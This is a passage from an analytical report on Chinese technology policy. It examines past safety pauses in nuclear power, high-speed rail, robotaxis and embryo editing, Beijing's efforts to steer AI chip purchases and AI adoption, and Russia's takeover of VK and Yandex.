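| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | More lenient |
| Since early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Unsettled |

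The account explains the generative AI rules well. The CAC drafted them in the style of the strict years, and the government softened them once officials saw how far Chinese companies had fallen behind. The account also explains why the NDRC gained influence over AI policy at the same time.

But this explanation rests on only one full cycle. Confidence is also hard to measure separately from policy, so there is a risk of inferring leaders' confidence from the strict policies it is supposed to explain. And if confidence and growth usually move together, as Carnegie argues, the record cannot show which matters more.

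Between 2017 and early 2020, growth was healthy but confidence was low, and policy was lenient. In the spring of 2022, confidence was still high but the economy was weak, and Beijing eased its campaign against the platforms eight months before ChatGPT appeared. These episodes suggest that Beijing tightens policy only when growth is healthy and confidence is high, which would predict leniency now.

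The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit that prediction very well, because regulators were becoming stricter while growth was low and investment was falling. China's economy grew by 4.5% in the third quarter, according to China Daily's *Improving demand fuels Q3 growth* (2026), which is at the bottom of the government's 4.5% to 5% target range. AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* calls that target the lowest in decades. Investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets fell 7.2% in the first nine months, according to Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 7.2 pct in first three quarters* (2026), and private investment fell 10.4%, according to EconoTimes' *China’s Investment Falls 7.2%, Putting Focus on Targeted Support* (2026).

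One explanation is that Beijing thinks much of this enforcement helps the economy. Officials say price wars and high commissions squeeze small businesses, and SAMR says lower commissions on the freight platform Huolala will save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year. Carnegie treats control and growth as competing goals, so its account does little to explain restrictions that leaders expect to help growth.

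This explanation works less well for AI companions, chatbots that act as a user's friend or partner. According to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026), a rule that took effect in July 2026 forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companion apps. Some users suspected that the government wanted to raise the birth rate. The rule fits Carnegie's view that renewed confidence encourages control. So do earlier reports that provincial officials were screening DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its employees had surrendered their passports. But companion apps probably add little to economic output, so the government could exercise control by banning them without doing much economic harm. Restricting the models that companies and local governments use in their daily work would do much more harm.

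## Has China ever paused a favoured technology because it was unsafe?

Beijing has sometimes responded to an accident by holding back an industry it was heavily promoting. It did so with nuclear power and high-speed rail in 2011 and with self-driving taxis in 2026. In 2018 it also stopped an experiment in editing the genes of human embryos. These are the closest precedents for a safety pause in AI because the state wanted all of these fields to succeed.

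| | Nuclear power | High-speed rail | Robotaxis | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fukushima accident, 11 March 2011 | Wenzhou crash, 23 July 2011 | Baidu outage in Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | He Jiankui's announcement, 25 November 2018 |
| Time until the order | 5 days | 18 days | 14 days for nationwide checks; permit freeze in April | 4 days |
| What stopped | New approvals and four approved reactors | New approvals and speeds above 300 km/h | New permits and Baidu's service in Wuhan | He's research |
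| What went on | Operating plants and about 25 under construction | Train services and much of the construction | Other companies' services | Laboratory research on early embryos; gene therapy |
| Length | 19 months on paper, four years in practice | Six years for the speed limit | About three months; four in Wuhan | Permanent for implanting edited embryos |
| Later changes | Stricter standards, newer designs, coastal sites only | More safety checks, slower expansion | Closer monitoring; a binding standard from 2027 | A specific crime from 2021 |

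### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In early 2011, China was building more reactors than any other country. On 16 March, five days after a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks of all existing projects, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. It also kept construction from starting on four reactors it had already approved (Fuqing 4, 5 and 6 and Yangjiang 4).

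World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants* reports that operating reactors kept generating power and work continued on the 25 then under construction. China had 14 reactors with just under 12 gigawatts of capacity before the accident, and 21 with about 19 gigawatts by December 2014. Capacity grew by about 60% while the government approved no new projects. Reactors take years to build, so a stop on approvals affects the number of working plants only much later.

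China stopped approving new nuclear plants only after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, although the State Council's own research office had warned in January that provinces and companies were too enthusiastic about building them. The office wanted a limit on older designs and a more independent safety regulator, whose staff of 1,000 needed to more than quadruple by 2020.

The review was substantive. According to the Belfer Center's *China’s Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima*, Beijing set four conditions for restarting approvals: inspections of all nuclear facilities, a stricter approval process, a new national safety plan and a revised development plan. The nuclear regulator submitted its inspection report and draft safety plan at the end of 2011. In February 2012 the State Council unexpectedly sent both back for more work, and it did not approve them until 31 May. Zhou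 (2012), in *China responds to Fukushima*, notes that the State Council rarely rejects proposals at that stage, because the agencies have normally settled their differences beforehand.

Inspectors said they found no major breaches of the rules. But their report identified 16 areas that needed work within three years, mostly emergency backup systems, flood protection and safety margins for earthquakes. Some plants had no guidelines for managing a severe accident.

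The safety plan limited new reactors to one case of core damage in 100,000 reactor-years and one large release of radiation in a million. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so 100 reactors that just met the limit would average one case of core damage every 1,000 years. The 14 older-style reactors that companies had planned but not begun building had to meet the new requirements, while the 22 already under construction needed only minor changes. Beijing thus accepted more risk from reactors on which companies had already spent more.

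Premier Wen Jiabao announced a "steady" return to nuclear construction in October 2012. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reported that the government would approve only a few projects a year, and only third-generation designs, which have better protection against severe accidents. Before Fukushima, companies had been planning more than 50 CPR-1000s, an older design. The pause therefore delayed the industry and redirected it toward newer technology.

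### How long did the nuclear pause last?

Builders soon began work on some of the reactors that the State Council had held back. But the first approval of a new project came only in 2015, for two more reactors at an existing plant in the north-eastern province of Liaoning (Fox Business' *China approves 1st nuclear power project since lifting post-Fukushima building moratorium*). By then the pause had lasted about four years, more than twice the official 19 months.

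Approvals stopped again after 2015, even though the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 had called for six to eight a year. China Youth Daily (2026) attributes the slowdown to Fukushima and dates the restart to 2019. Fukushima probably wasn't the only cause. China was still finishing its first four AP1000 reactors, an American design, and problems with their coolant pumps delayed the start of a larger Chinese version. Electricity demand had also grown more slowly than planners expected.

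Since 2019 the government has approved 62 reactors, nearly 80% of them in the past five years. It approved the latest eight on 31 July 2026, when the State Council told builders to follow the highest global safety standards, according to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026). An international review in 2025 praised China's progress in regulating nuclear safety but said the regulator's staff must keep pace with the industry. The State Council's research office had raised a similar concern in 2011.

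The pause and the slow recovery left China with fewer reactors than it had planned. It missed its targets of 58 gigawatts by 2020 and 70 by 2025, as Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* (2026) reports. At the end of 2025 it had about 62 gigawatts. Before Fukushima, some projections had put capacity at 70 to 80 gigawatts by 2020. Those projections may have been unrealistic, and not all of the shortfall came from the pause. But for many years the government accepted a much smaller industry than it had once wanted. Its new target is 110 gigawatts by 2030, though CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* doubts whether China can add the equivalent of about 40 large reactors in five years.

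The pause has never ended at inland sites. Before the Fukushima accident, companies expected to start building large plants at Taohuajiang in Hunan, Xianning in Hubei and Pengze in Jiangxi. The accident raised fears that an inland plant could pollute a river or run short of cooling water in a drought. The plan for 2016 to 2020 called for "active preparatory work" on inland plants, but all of China's nuclear plants are still in eight coastal provinces, according to National Business Daily (2026). The government's new plan for the power system, which the newspaper summarized in August 2026, mentions only coastal bases. The temporary pause has lasted 15 years at these inland sites and now looks much like a halt.

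### How did other countries respond to Fukushima?

Germany acted a day earlier than China and went much further. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors in 2010. On 15 March 2011 it announced that the seven oldest would shut for three months. That summer parliament voted to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

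All of Japan's reactors stopped after the 2011 Fukushima accident, although the government never ordered a nationwide shutdown. Operators had to shut each one for inspection about every 13 months, and local leaders were then unwilling to let them restart. By May 2012, none of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the accident was running. Two restarted that summer, but most had to wait for a new regulator to write stricter standards and then inspect each plant. Only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. In the United States, by contrast, the regulator licensed two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012, less than a year after the accident.

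The Belfer Center described China as the only major nuclear country that suspended approvals of new plants, but few other countries had many new plants to approve. Switzerland, which has a small nuclear industry, had suspended approvals two days before China did.

Regime type therefore explains little about whether a government restricted nuclear power after Fukushima. Democracies' responses ranged from closing the whole industry to carrying on almost as before. Public opinion and electoral timing seem to matter more. Merkel's party faced an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg less than two weeks after she announced the shutdown, and lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens.

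Regime type explains more about what happened after each government's first order. German power companies went to court, and in 2013 judges in the state of Hesse ruled that officials had shut the Biblis plant unlawfully. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. In China the main nuclear builders belong to the state, and none is known to have challenged the pause in court. Chinese leaders could also resume construction without winning an election or persuading a hostile local governor. This lack of opposition made the pause easy both to impose and to end, but the inland sites are still empty, which suggests that even Beijing may hesitate when people fear for their water.

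### High-speed rail after the Wenzhou crash

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near the eastern city of Wenzhou. The crash killed 40 people and injured 172, according to *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012). On 10 August the State Council suspended approvals of new railway projects, ordered safety checks and told operators to run trains more slowly.

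The crash happened after lightning damaged badly designed signalling equipment, which then failed to show that a train was on the track ahead. Official investigators blamed faulty design and poor management. Speed was not the cause, and the train behind was travelling at only about 100 km/h when it hit. Lowering the speed limit gave drivers and equipment more margin for error, but it did not repair the signals. The government could also do this quickly, and every passenger would notice.

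The limit was only partly a response to the crash. In February 2011, the leadership removed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, over corruption. His successor announced in April that the fastest trains would slow from 350 to 300 km/h in July, partly for safety and partly to make tickets cheaper. Trains on some lines were still running at 350 km/h when the crash happened, and they slowed down in August. This is a rare example of Chinese officials becoming more cautious before a major accident, though it took a political scandal and a change of minister.

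Debt, as well as safety, slowed construction. The railway ministry had borrowed heavily, and Yang and Cao report that a financing crisis was delaying projects and that the crash cast further doubt on the ministry's ability to repay. The government admitted that it had expanded the network too fast, and it revised its construction plans. But it kept the strategy of four north–south and four east–west lines, and did not cut investment for 2012. In 2013 it abolished the ministry, which had both run and regulated the railways, and gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

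China restored the 350 km/h limit in 2017, when it introduced a new generation of trains. The higher speed cut an hour from the five-and-a-half-hour journey between Beijing and Shanghai (NPR, 2017). The lower speed limit, the longest-lasting of the restrictions, had made journeys slower but had not stopped the high-speed network from growing. By 2017 it was the largest in the world, with more than 20,000 kilometres of track.

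### Robotaxis after the Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the technology company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. More than 100 stalled, according to Chinese media. Shuzhi Yanjiushe (2026), a Chinese technology commentary account, put the number at 80 to 100 and reported that several other vehicles had crashed while trying to avoid them. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. The emergency buttons in the cars did not bring help, so traffic police rescued people.

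According to the commentary, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers. They followed their built-in rule for minimizing risk, which was to stop where they were. Stopping may be sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when dozens of cars do it on a ring road. Local police blamed a system fault. By late July neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, whereas the government had released a 50-page report on the Wenzhou crash within about five months of it.

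Baidu's service in Wuhan stopped the next day. On 14 April, three ministries told local governments to inspect their own robotaxi trials and strengthen supervision (CGTN, 2026). Later that month, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (Bloomberg, in The Star) reported that regulators had also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new tests or enter new cities.

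Baidu's rivals could keep their existing cars on the road. Pony AI said its services in four large cities were running normally and that it was still preparing to enter two more. WeRide's services continued across more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to Reuters.

The freeze is less certain than the other measures because the government never announced it. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. Anonymous sources also described how the freeze ended, telling Bloomberg in July that regulators had finished their review in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). One of the first new permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, a city that had also made it easier for robotaxi companies to enter the market. By 3 August, people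 could again book Baidu's cars in three districts of Wuhan, according to the news site ifeng (2026).

A new national safety standard came out at almost the same time. It covers cars that can drive themselves in at least some conditions and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). These cars must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to the ministry's announcement in Legal Daily (2026). The final draft also required a car to handle a lost connection without depending on remote help.

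That requirement addresses the apparent cause of the Wuhan outage, but the industry ministry, MIIT, had started work on the standard as a whole in 2025, before the outage. Regulators resumed permits about a year before the standard becomes binding, whereas with nuclear power the government waited for its new safety plan before allowing construction to return to normal.

Chinese regulators had earlier frozen robotaxi approvals for several months after people in Wuhan protested in 2024 that Baidu's robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work. They resumed approvals in early 2025. The 2026 freeze followed a safety failure, but officials' fear of public anger may also have contributed to it. Bloomberg reported that Beijing was weighing public resentment over jobs lost to AI against its wish to compete with American companies.

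### Gene-edited babies

On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had helped create the first babies from gene-edited embryos. He had altered a gene called CCR5 to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. Editing an embryo changes the germline, the cells that pass genes to future generations, so any mistake could also affect the girls' descendants.

Chinese officials ordered He to stop his work four days later. Guidelines from 2003 already forbade scientists to implant edited embryos, but they carried no serious penalties. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court therefore convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. A change to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Ethical guidelines issued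 in 2024 rule out any clinical research that edits the germline.

Beijing banned one step in research and allowed related work to continue. Scientists could still edit human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilization, and could develop gene therapies whose effects patients do not pass on to their children. China was a leader in both fields. Chinese scientists had published the first study of gene editing in human embryos in 2015 and begun the first human trial of cells edited with CRISPR, a common gene-editing tool, in 2016. Nuclear power, trains and robotaxis were already in commercial or public use, but nobody was yet selling edited embryos.

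This is still weak evidence that Beijing would give up valuable research. Many other countries already prohibited the same experiment, scientists in China and abroad had condemned it, and no Chinese industry depended on it. The case also shows how hard it is to detect forbidden research. He Jiankui had worked with patients and hospital staff, but the government apparently learned of the births only when he and journalists made them public. Another woman was already pregnant when officials stopped his work, and a third child from the experiment was born in 2019.

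### When do accidents lead to a pause?

All four orders followed events that the government could not hide or ignore. Fukushima was on television around the world, passengers and witnesses posted about the Wenzhou crash online, and the stalled robotaxis blocked main roads. Expert warnings alone had less effect, as the research office's report on nuclear power shows. But judging from these cases alone exaggerates the importance of accidents, because quiet decisions to slow a technology attract less attention.

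Accidents do not always lead to a pause. In March 2025 a Xiaomi electric car crashed in Anhui province shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering, killing three young women. The following month regulators tightened the rules on advertising and software updates but let carmakers keep selling such systems. The Wuhan outage led to a tougher response, although it killed nobody. One likely reason is that driver assistance was already a selling point in millions of ordinary cars, whereas robotaxis were a small business that depended on permits.

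Withholding approvals was also easy to enforce because, as with Ant's share listing, nobody could go ahead in secret. Companies that already have permits can keep earning money, and may benefit because new competitors cannot enter. This probably explains why the nuclear and robotaxi pauses met little open resistance, unlike the bans on tutoring and bitcoin mining, which took away people's existing income.

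This approach does little about dangers that already exist. China kept building older reactors while it redesigned future ones, and other companies' robotaxis stayed on the road before anyone had publicly explained why Baidu's had failed. Inspections can reduce the remaining risk, but only if officials are willing to shut down whatever they find unsafe. After Fukushima, the State Council ordered an immediate halt to any nuclear construction that failed its safety checks, but the inspectors did not report any that had failed.

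## Can the state redirect an industry as well as stop it?

Redirecting an industry is usually harder than stopping it. Officials can stop a company by withholding a permit, but to move its money and engineers elsewhere, they also need an alternative that works, which they cannot create by decree. After Fukushima, Beijing stopped approving new reactors within five days, but builders then took years to get the newer designs working.

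### The state's tools

Chinese officials mainly use five tools to redirect an industry.

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State venture funds | Officials invest public money in start-ups in chosen fields | Managers may choose weak or well-connected companies |
| Procurement | Public bodies buy the favoured product or exclude its rivals | Sellers may design for officials instead of other customers |
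| Listing preferences | Regulators make it easier for favoured companies to sell shares | Companies can relabel themselves |
| Adoption targets | The centre says how widely people should use a technology by a certain date | Officials can reach the number without changing much |
| Informal instructions | Officials privately tell companies what to buy or build | Outsiders cannot easily tell how firm the order is |

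China already had many state venture funds when Beijing published its AI plan in 2017, and the plan redirected them toward AI. The first fund dated from 2005, and governments created about 1,400 between 2013 and 2018, an average of 238 a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Private investors clustered on the coast, but state funds operated across the country, so Beijing could finance AI companies in inland regions with little private capital. However, those regions may have attracted little private capital because they had few promising start-ups.

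Chinese start-ups attracted 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, up from 11% a year earlier and ten percentage points above the American share. But a few very large deals can shift such a figure, and it excludes what companies like Google spend on their own research.

Procurement probably did more for facial recognition. Chinese authorities deployed AI surveillance systems widely, and by the early 2020s China's SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market. The state was a good customer because it knew what it wanted and the product worked. However, Carnegie notes that Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of specific applications, such as surveillance and speech recognition. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, they found that China was behind in general-purpose models despite years of heavy investment. A state can therefore succeed in redirecting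 an industry but choose the wrong goal.

In a DigiChina forum, a contributor from the Center for Strategic and International Studies described China's national chip investment fund as plagued by corruption and said that Beijing would need a new approach.

Listing rules also favour chips and similar industries. Shanghai's STAR board, where Ant had planned to sell shares, opened in 2019 for technology companies. In April 2021 regulators tightened its entry rules to restrict financial-technology firms and companies whose main innovation was a new business model.

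### Did the platform crackdown push money into "hard technology"?

Chinese officials use "hard technology" for fields such as chips, batteries and robots, as opposed to shopping or gaming apps. Baidu announced its first AI chip in 2018 and Alibaba in 2019, so both companies were moving into these fields before regulators stopped Ant's listing. Even so, a popular view is that the crackdown on platform companies pushed money and talent from apps into hard technology. The same DigiChina contributor named the need to focus on hard technology as one of the forces behind the campaign, and said that the two companies had responded by investing more in chip design and AI.

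Rong and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much venture investment could have moved from platform industries to others. Their 41 platform industries attracted about 170 fewer investments in the year after the February 2021 antitrust guidelines than in the year before, while the 127 other industries attracted about 2,040 more. If every industry would have gained the same number without the guidelines, the platform industries would have gained about 460 of the total increase of 1,870. They lost 170 instead, so about 630 investments would have moved to other industries, less than a third of those industries' gain. The rest must have come from a general boom in venture investment, which other countries also had in 2021.

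Even the 630 investments can't be evidence of a move into hard technology, because the data leave out the state-promoted industries in "Made in China 2025", whose priorities included robots, electric vehicles, new materials and the information technology that covers chips. The boom in the data was therefore in industries that were neither close to the platforms nor high on the state's list. Rong and colleagues also counted the investors in each deal, about 2.5 on average, without weighting by value. An investor who stopped backing several small apps to finance one chip company might have moved more money while making fewer investments.

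The data on new companies are even less reliable. The Financial Times caused alarm in 2024 with figures from IT Juzi, a Chinese database, in which the number of start-ups founded each year fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. A company may not be added to a database until it raises money or attracts attention, which can take years, so counts for the most recent years are always too low. Coverage also varies greatly between databases. For the two years from February 2020, Rong and colleagues found 7,484 new companies in IT Juzi and 19,196 in a rival database, Jingzhun. The number of new companies probably did fall, given the weak economy after 2021, but a fall of 98% in five years is hard to believe.

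The crackdown also overlapped with American export controls and China's economic slowdown. Rong and colleagues' data end in January 2022, before the October 2022 chip controls and the worst of the slowdown, so neither can explain their results. But the United States had been restricting Huawei's access to chips since 2019, which gave investors a reason to back Chinese chipmakers even without the crackdown. A better test would track individual investors and compare those who had invested heavily in platform companies with those who had not. If the crackdown redirected money, the first group should have moved into chips and batteries faster.

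The claim is weakest for batteries. China had subsidized electric cars since 2009, and the Chinese company CATL was already the world's largest maker of car batteries several years before the crackdown. Hiring at the large platforms kept falling in 2022, according to the Rhodium Group analyst in the DigiChina forum, but there is little evidence of where people went instead. Someone who builds shopping apps cannot easily become a battery chemist. Moving into AI is easier, and many engineers could do so without leaving Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance.

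The crackdown probably made hard technology more attractive by making its main competitor for capital riskier. Subsidies and American sanctions seem to have mattered more, since both began earlier and applied directly to the industries that grew.

### Telling companies not to buy Nvidia chips

AI chips are a clearer test because Beijing has told companies which products to avoid and which to buy instead. The American company Nvidia makes the chips that most developers prefer for training AI models. The United States bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so the company designed weaker versions for the Chinese market. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about the security of one of these, the H20, and discouraged companies from buying it. In September the CAC told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the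 Financial Times. Reuters reported in November that officials had also ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and remove foreign ones from projects that were less than 30% complete.

In December 2025 Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much better chip. Beijing was now the main obstacle. Its officials feared that a flood of American chips would hold back domestic chipmakers and create a cybersecurity risk, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Five months later, Nvidia's finance chief said the company had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales in China.

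So companies complied almost completely with the import restriction. It was easy to enforce because customs officers can stop chips at the border and only a few companies buy them in large numbers. But Chinese companies still needed more computing power than domestic suppliers could provide. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times reported that the total might be under 200,000, less than half the number of newer Nvidia chips that a single large data centre can use. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training capacity and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

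ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

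Companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. They began doing this to get around American export controls, but it also weakened Beijing's effort to make them depend on Chinese chips. Beijing seems to have accepted the compromise, since it was asking companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland anyway. This protected the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers while letting AI developers train their models abroad.

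Washington then closed much of this route. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and the rule took effect three days later. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), citing four anonymous sources, reported that within weeks the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent was considering moving as much as half.

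The plans these companies abandoned show the limits of Beijing's earlier instructions. More than a year after officials began discouraging purchases, Tencent still intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and Alibaba planned to spend even more overseas on Nvidia chips and related hardware. Beijing did have some influence. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites market sources who said that large AI companies were buying more domestic chips and that the government was pressing them directly to do so. But the companies kept using Nvidia's chips wherever they could, and the American rule seems to have changed their 2027 plans more than Beijing's pressure did.

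### Can Chinese chips replace Nvidia's?

Running a finished model, known as inference, is easier for chips than training one. Many chips can answer different users' questions separately, so if one fails, the others continue. When developers train a large model, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results. A slow connection delays all of them, and a fault can stop the whole run. Developers also need software that divides the work efficiently, and most have spent years writing theirs for Nvidia's chips.

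In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not. Officials had encouraged it to do so after the success of R1, the Financial Times reported that August. The training failed repeatedly, even though Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend chips only for inference.

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that a team including Huawei has since completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training teaches an existing model to follow instructions and safety rules. The team updated all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, which is harder than updating a small part of them. But the model had already learned most of what it knew in pre-training, which uses huge amounts of data. The government of Shenzhen,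 Huawei's home city, announced the result and had an interest in making it sound impressive.

DeepSeek now plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that a newer chip, the Ascend 950, would handle most of the training. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that both companies want this to succeed because DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to prove that its chips work. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software tools, and Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. They consider Huawei's software and hardware already mature. That is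 plausible for inference, but V5 will be a much better test of whether they are mature enough for training than any software release.

Even if domestic chips are good, companies may not be able to get enough of them. AsiaOne's sources said that Chinese production could not meet demand. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers because of the American rules. If every company follows an instruction to buy domestic chips, most will just wait longer for them.

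Some of the money may therefore never reach Chinese chipmakers. The sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, and one said Tencent would spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. The developer Moonshot warned that without overseas chips, the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. Even Tao (2026), writing in the state-run Global Times, acknowledged in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that training frontier models would be difficult, but predicted that demand for cheap AI services would speed up the switch to Chinese chips.

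Beijing could probably finish moving inference to Chinese chips within a few years, since they can already run it and cost is the main concern. Moving training depends more on whether DeepSeek succeeds with V5 and whether manufacturers can make enough chips. Until both happen, stricter instructions to avoid Nvidia would mostly slow China's own developers, which may be why officials relaxed the existing instructions in July.

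### Do the "AI+" targets measure anything?

Beijing is also trying to redirect the users of AI. In August 2025 the State Council launched the "AI+" initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The council's target is for the use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), smart devices and similar applications to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

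The State Council did not say whether these are percentages of people, companies, devices or government offices, or how often someone has to use an agent to count as a user. Officials could therefore choose a definition later that makes the target easy to meet.

Ordinary replacement of old devices might be enough to meet the target. If people replace their phones every three years and every phone sold since August 2025 has a built-in AI agent, about 78% of phones would have one by the end of 2027, even if most owners never opened it. Manufacturers would have met the target mainly by adding a feature to phones people were going to buy anyway.

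Local officials have similar options. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, China's leaders encouraged local governments to speed up their use of AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A county can comply by installing a chatbot on its website and reporting the installation to the province. Superiors can count installations, like the tax receipts and births of the 1990s, much more easily than they can measure improvements in services, and an official gains nothing by reporting that nobody uses the chatbot.

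The targets could still change behaviour. Banks, state companies and local governments learn from them that AI projects are politically safe, and some people who try a tool to meet a quota will keep using it because it helps. Better evidence of change would be how much companies pay for AI services after subsidies end, how many people return to an agent each week, and whether offices process applications faster once they adopt one.

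## How far does Russia control its technology companies, and at what cost?

Russia has taken more direct control of its technology companies than China has. Chinese regulators fined Alibaba and bought small stakes in some of its subsidiaries, but they left the company itself in private hands. In Russia, owners close to the Kremlin took over VK, which runs the country's largest social network, in 2021. The foreign parent of Yandex, the leading search company, had to sell its Russian business in 2024. Telegram, a messaging app whose Russian founder moved it abroad, has been much harder to control.

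### How VKontakte changed hands

Pavel Durov co-founded the social network VKontakte in 2006. In December 2013, the Federal Security Service (FSB) demanded data on the people who ran pages supporting the protests in Ukraine, and Durov refused. He sold his 12% stake the following month, lost his job as chief executive in April 2014 and left the country. That September, an internet company controlled by the billionaire Alisher Usmanov bought the rest of VKontakte, and it later took the name VK. Durov had also been in a dispute with another shareholder, so it is hard to say how much of this the security services caused.

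The second transfer, in December 2021, was clearly political. The holding company MF Technologies held 57.3% of VK's votes. Usmanov sold his share of it to the insurer Sogaz, which Putin's ally Yuri Kovalchuk and his family control, according to The Bell's *Russia takes direct control of top social media networks*. Sogaz and the state-owned Gazprombank then each held 45% of MF Technologies, and the state defence corporation Rostec held the remaining 10%. Gazprombank had bought most of its share a week earlier from Sber, another state-controlled bank, according to EWDN's *Russian state strengthens control over leading Internet group VK*. Later that month Vladimir Kiriyenko, the son of a senior Kremlin official, became VK's chief executive.

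Sogaz and a media subsidiary of Gazprombank gained a majority of the votes in VK with an economic interest of less than 5%, because some VK shares carry extra votes (The Moscow Times, *Gazprom Gains Control of Russia’s Top Social Network*). The takeover came almost three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the sanctions that followed cannot explain it. China's 1% golden shares also give the state more influence than its investment would normally bring, but they do not let it outvote the other shareholders.

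### The sale of Yandex

Yandex began as a search engine and expanded into taxis, deliveries and online shopping. Its parent company was Dutch and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York, which made a quick state takeover difficult, but the state had other ways to influence it. In 2019 Yandex set up a foundation with the power to block large share sales. In September 2022 it handed its most politically sensitive products, its news service and blogging platform, to the state-linked company VK. The rest of Yandex moved to state-linked owners later.

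Sanctions then made the company's structure unworkable. Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex shares days after the invasion, and co-founder Arkady Volozh resigned as chief executive when the European Union sanctioned him, according to Daily Excelsior's *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for USD 5 billion*. After more than 18 months of planning and negotiation, Yandex's parent company agreed in February 2024 to sell all its Russian businesses for 475 billion roubles.

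The Russian state limited the price Yandex could get for the businesses it was selling. According to Yandex's announcement (2024), companies from countries that Russia considered "unfriendly" could sell Russian assets only at a discount of at least 50% to their fair value. The stock market valued the whole group at 918 billion roubles ($10.2 billion), and the businesses for sale brought in more than 95% of its revenue. The government later raised the minimum discount to 60%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Russian Countermeasures*.

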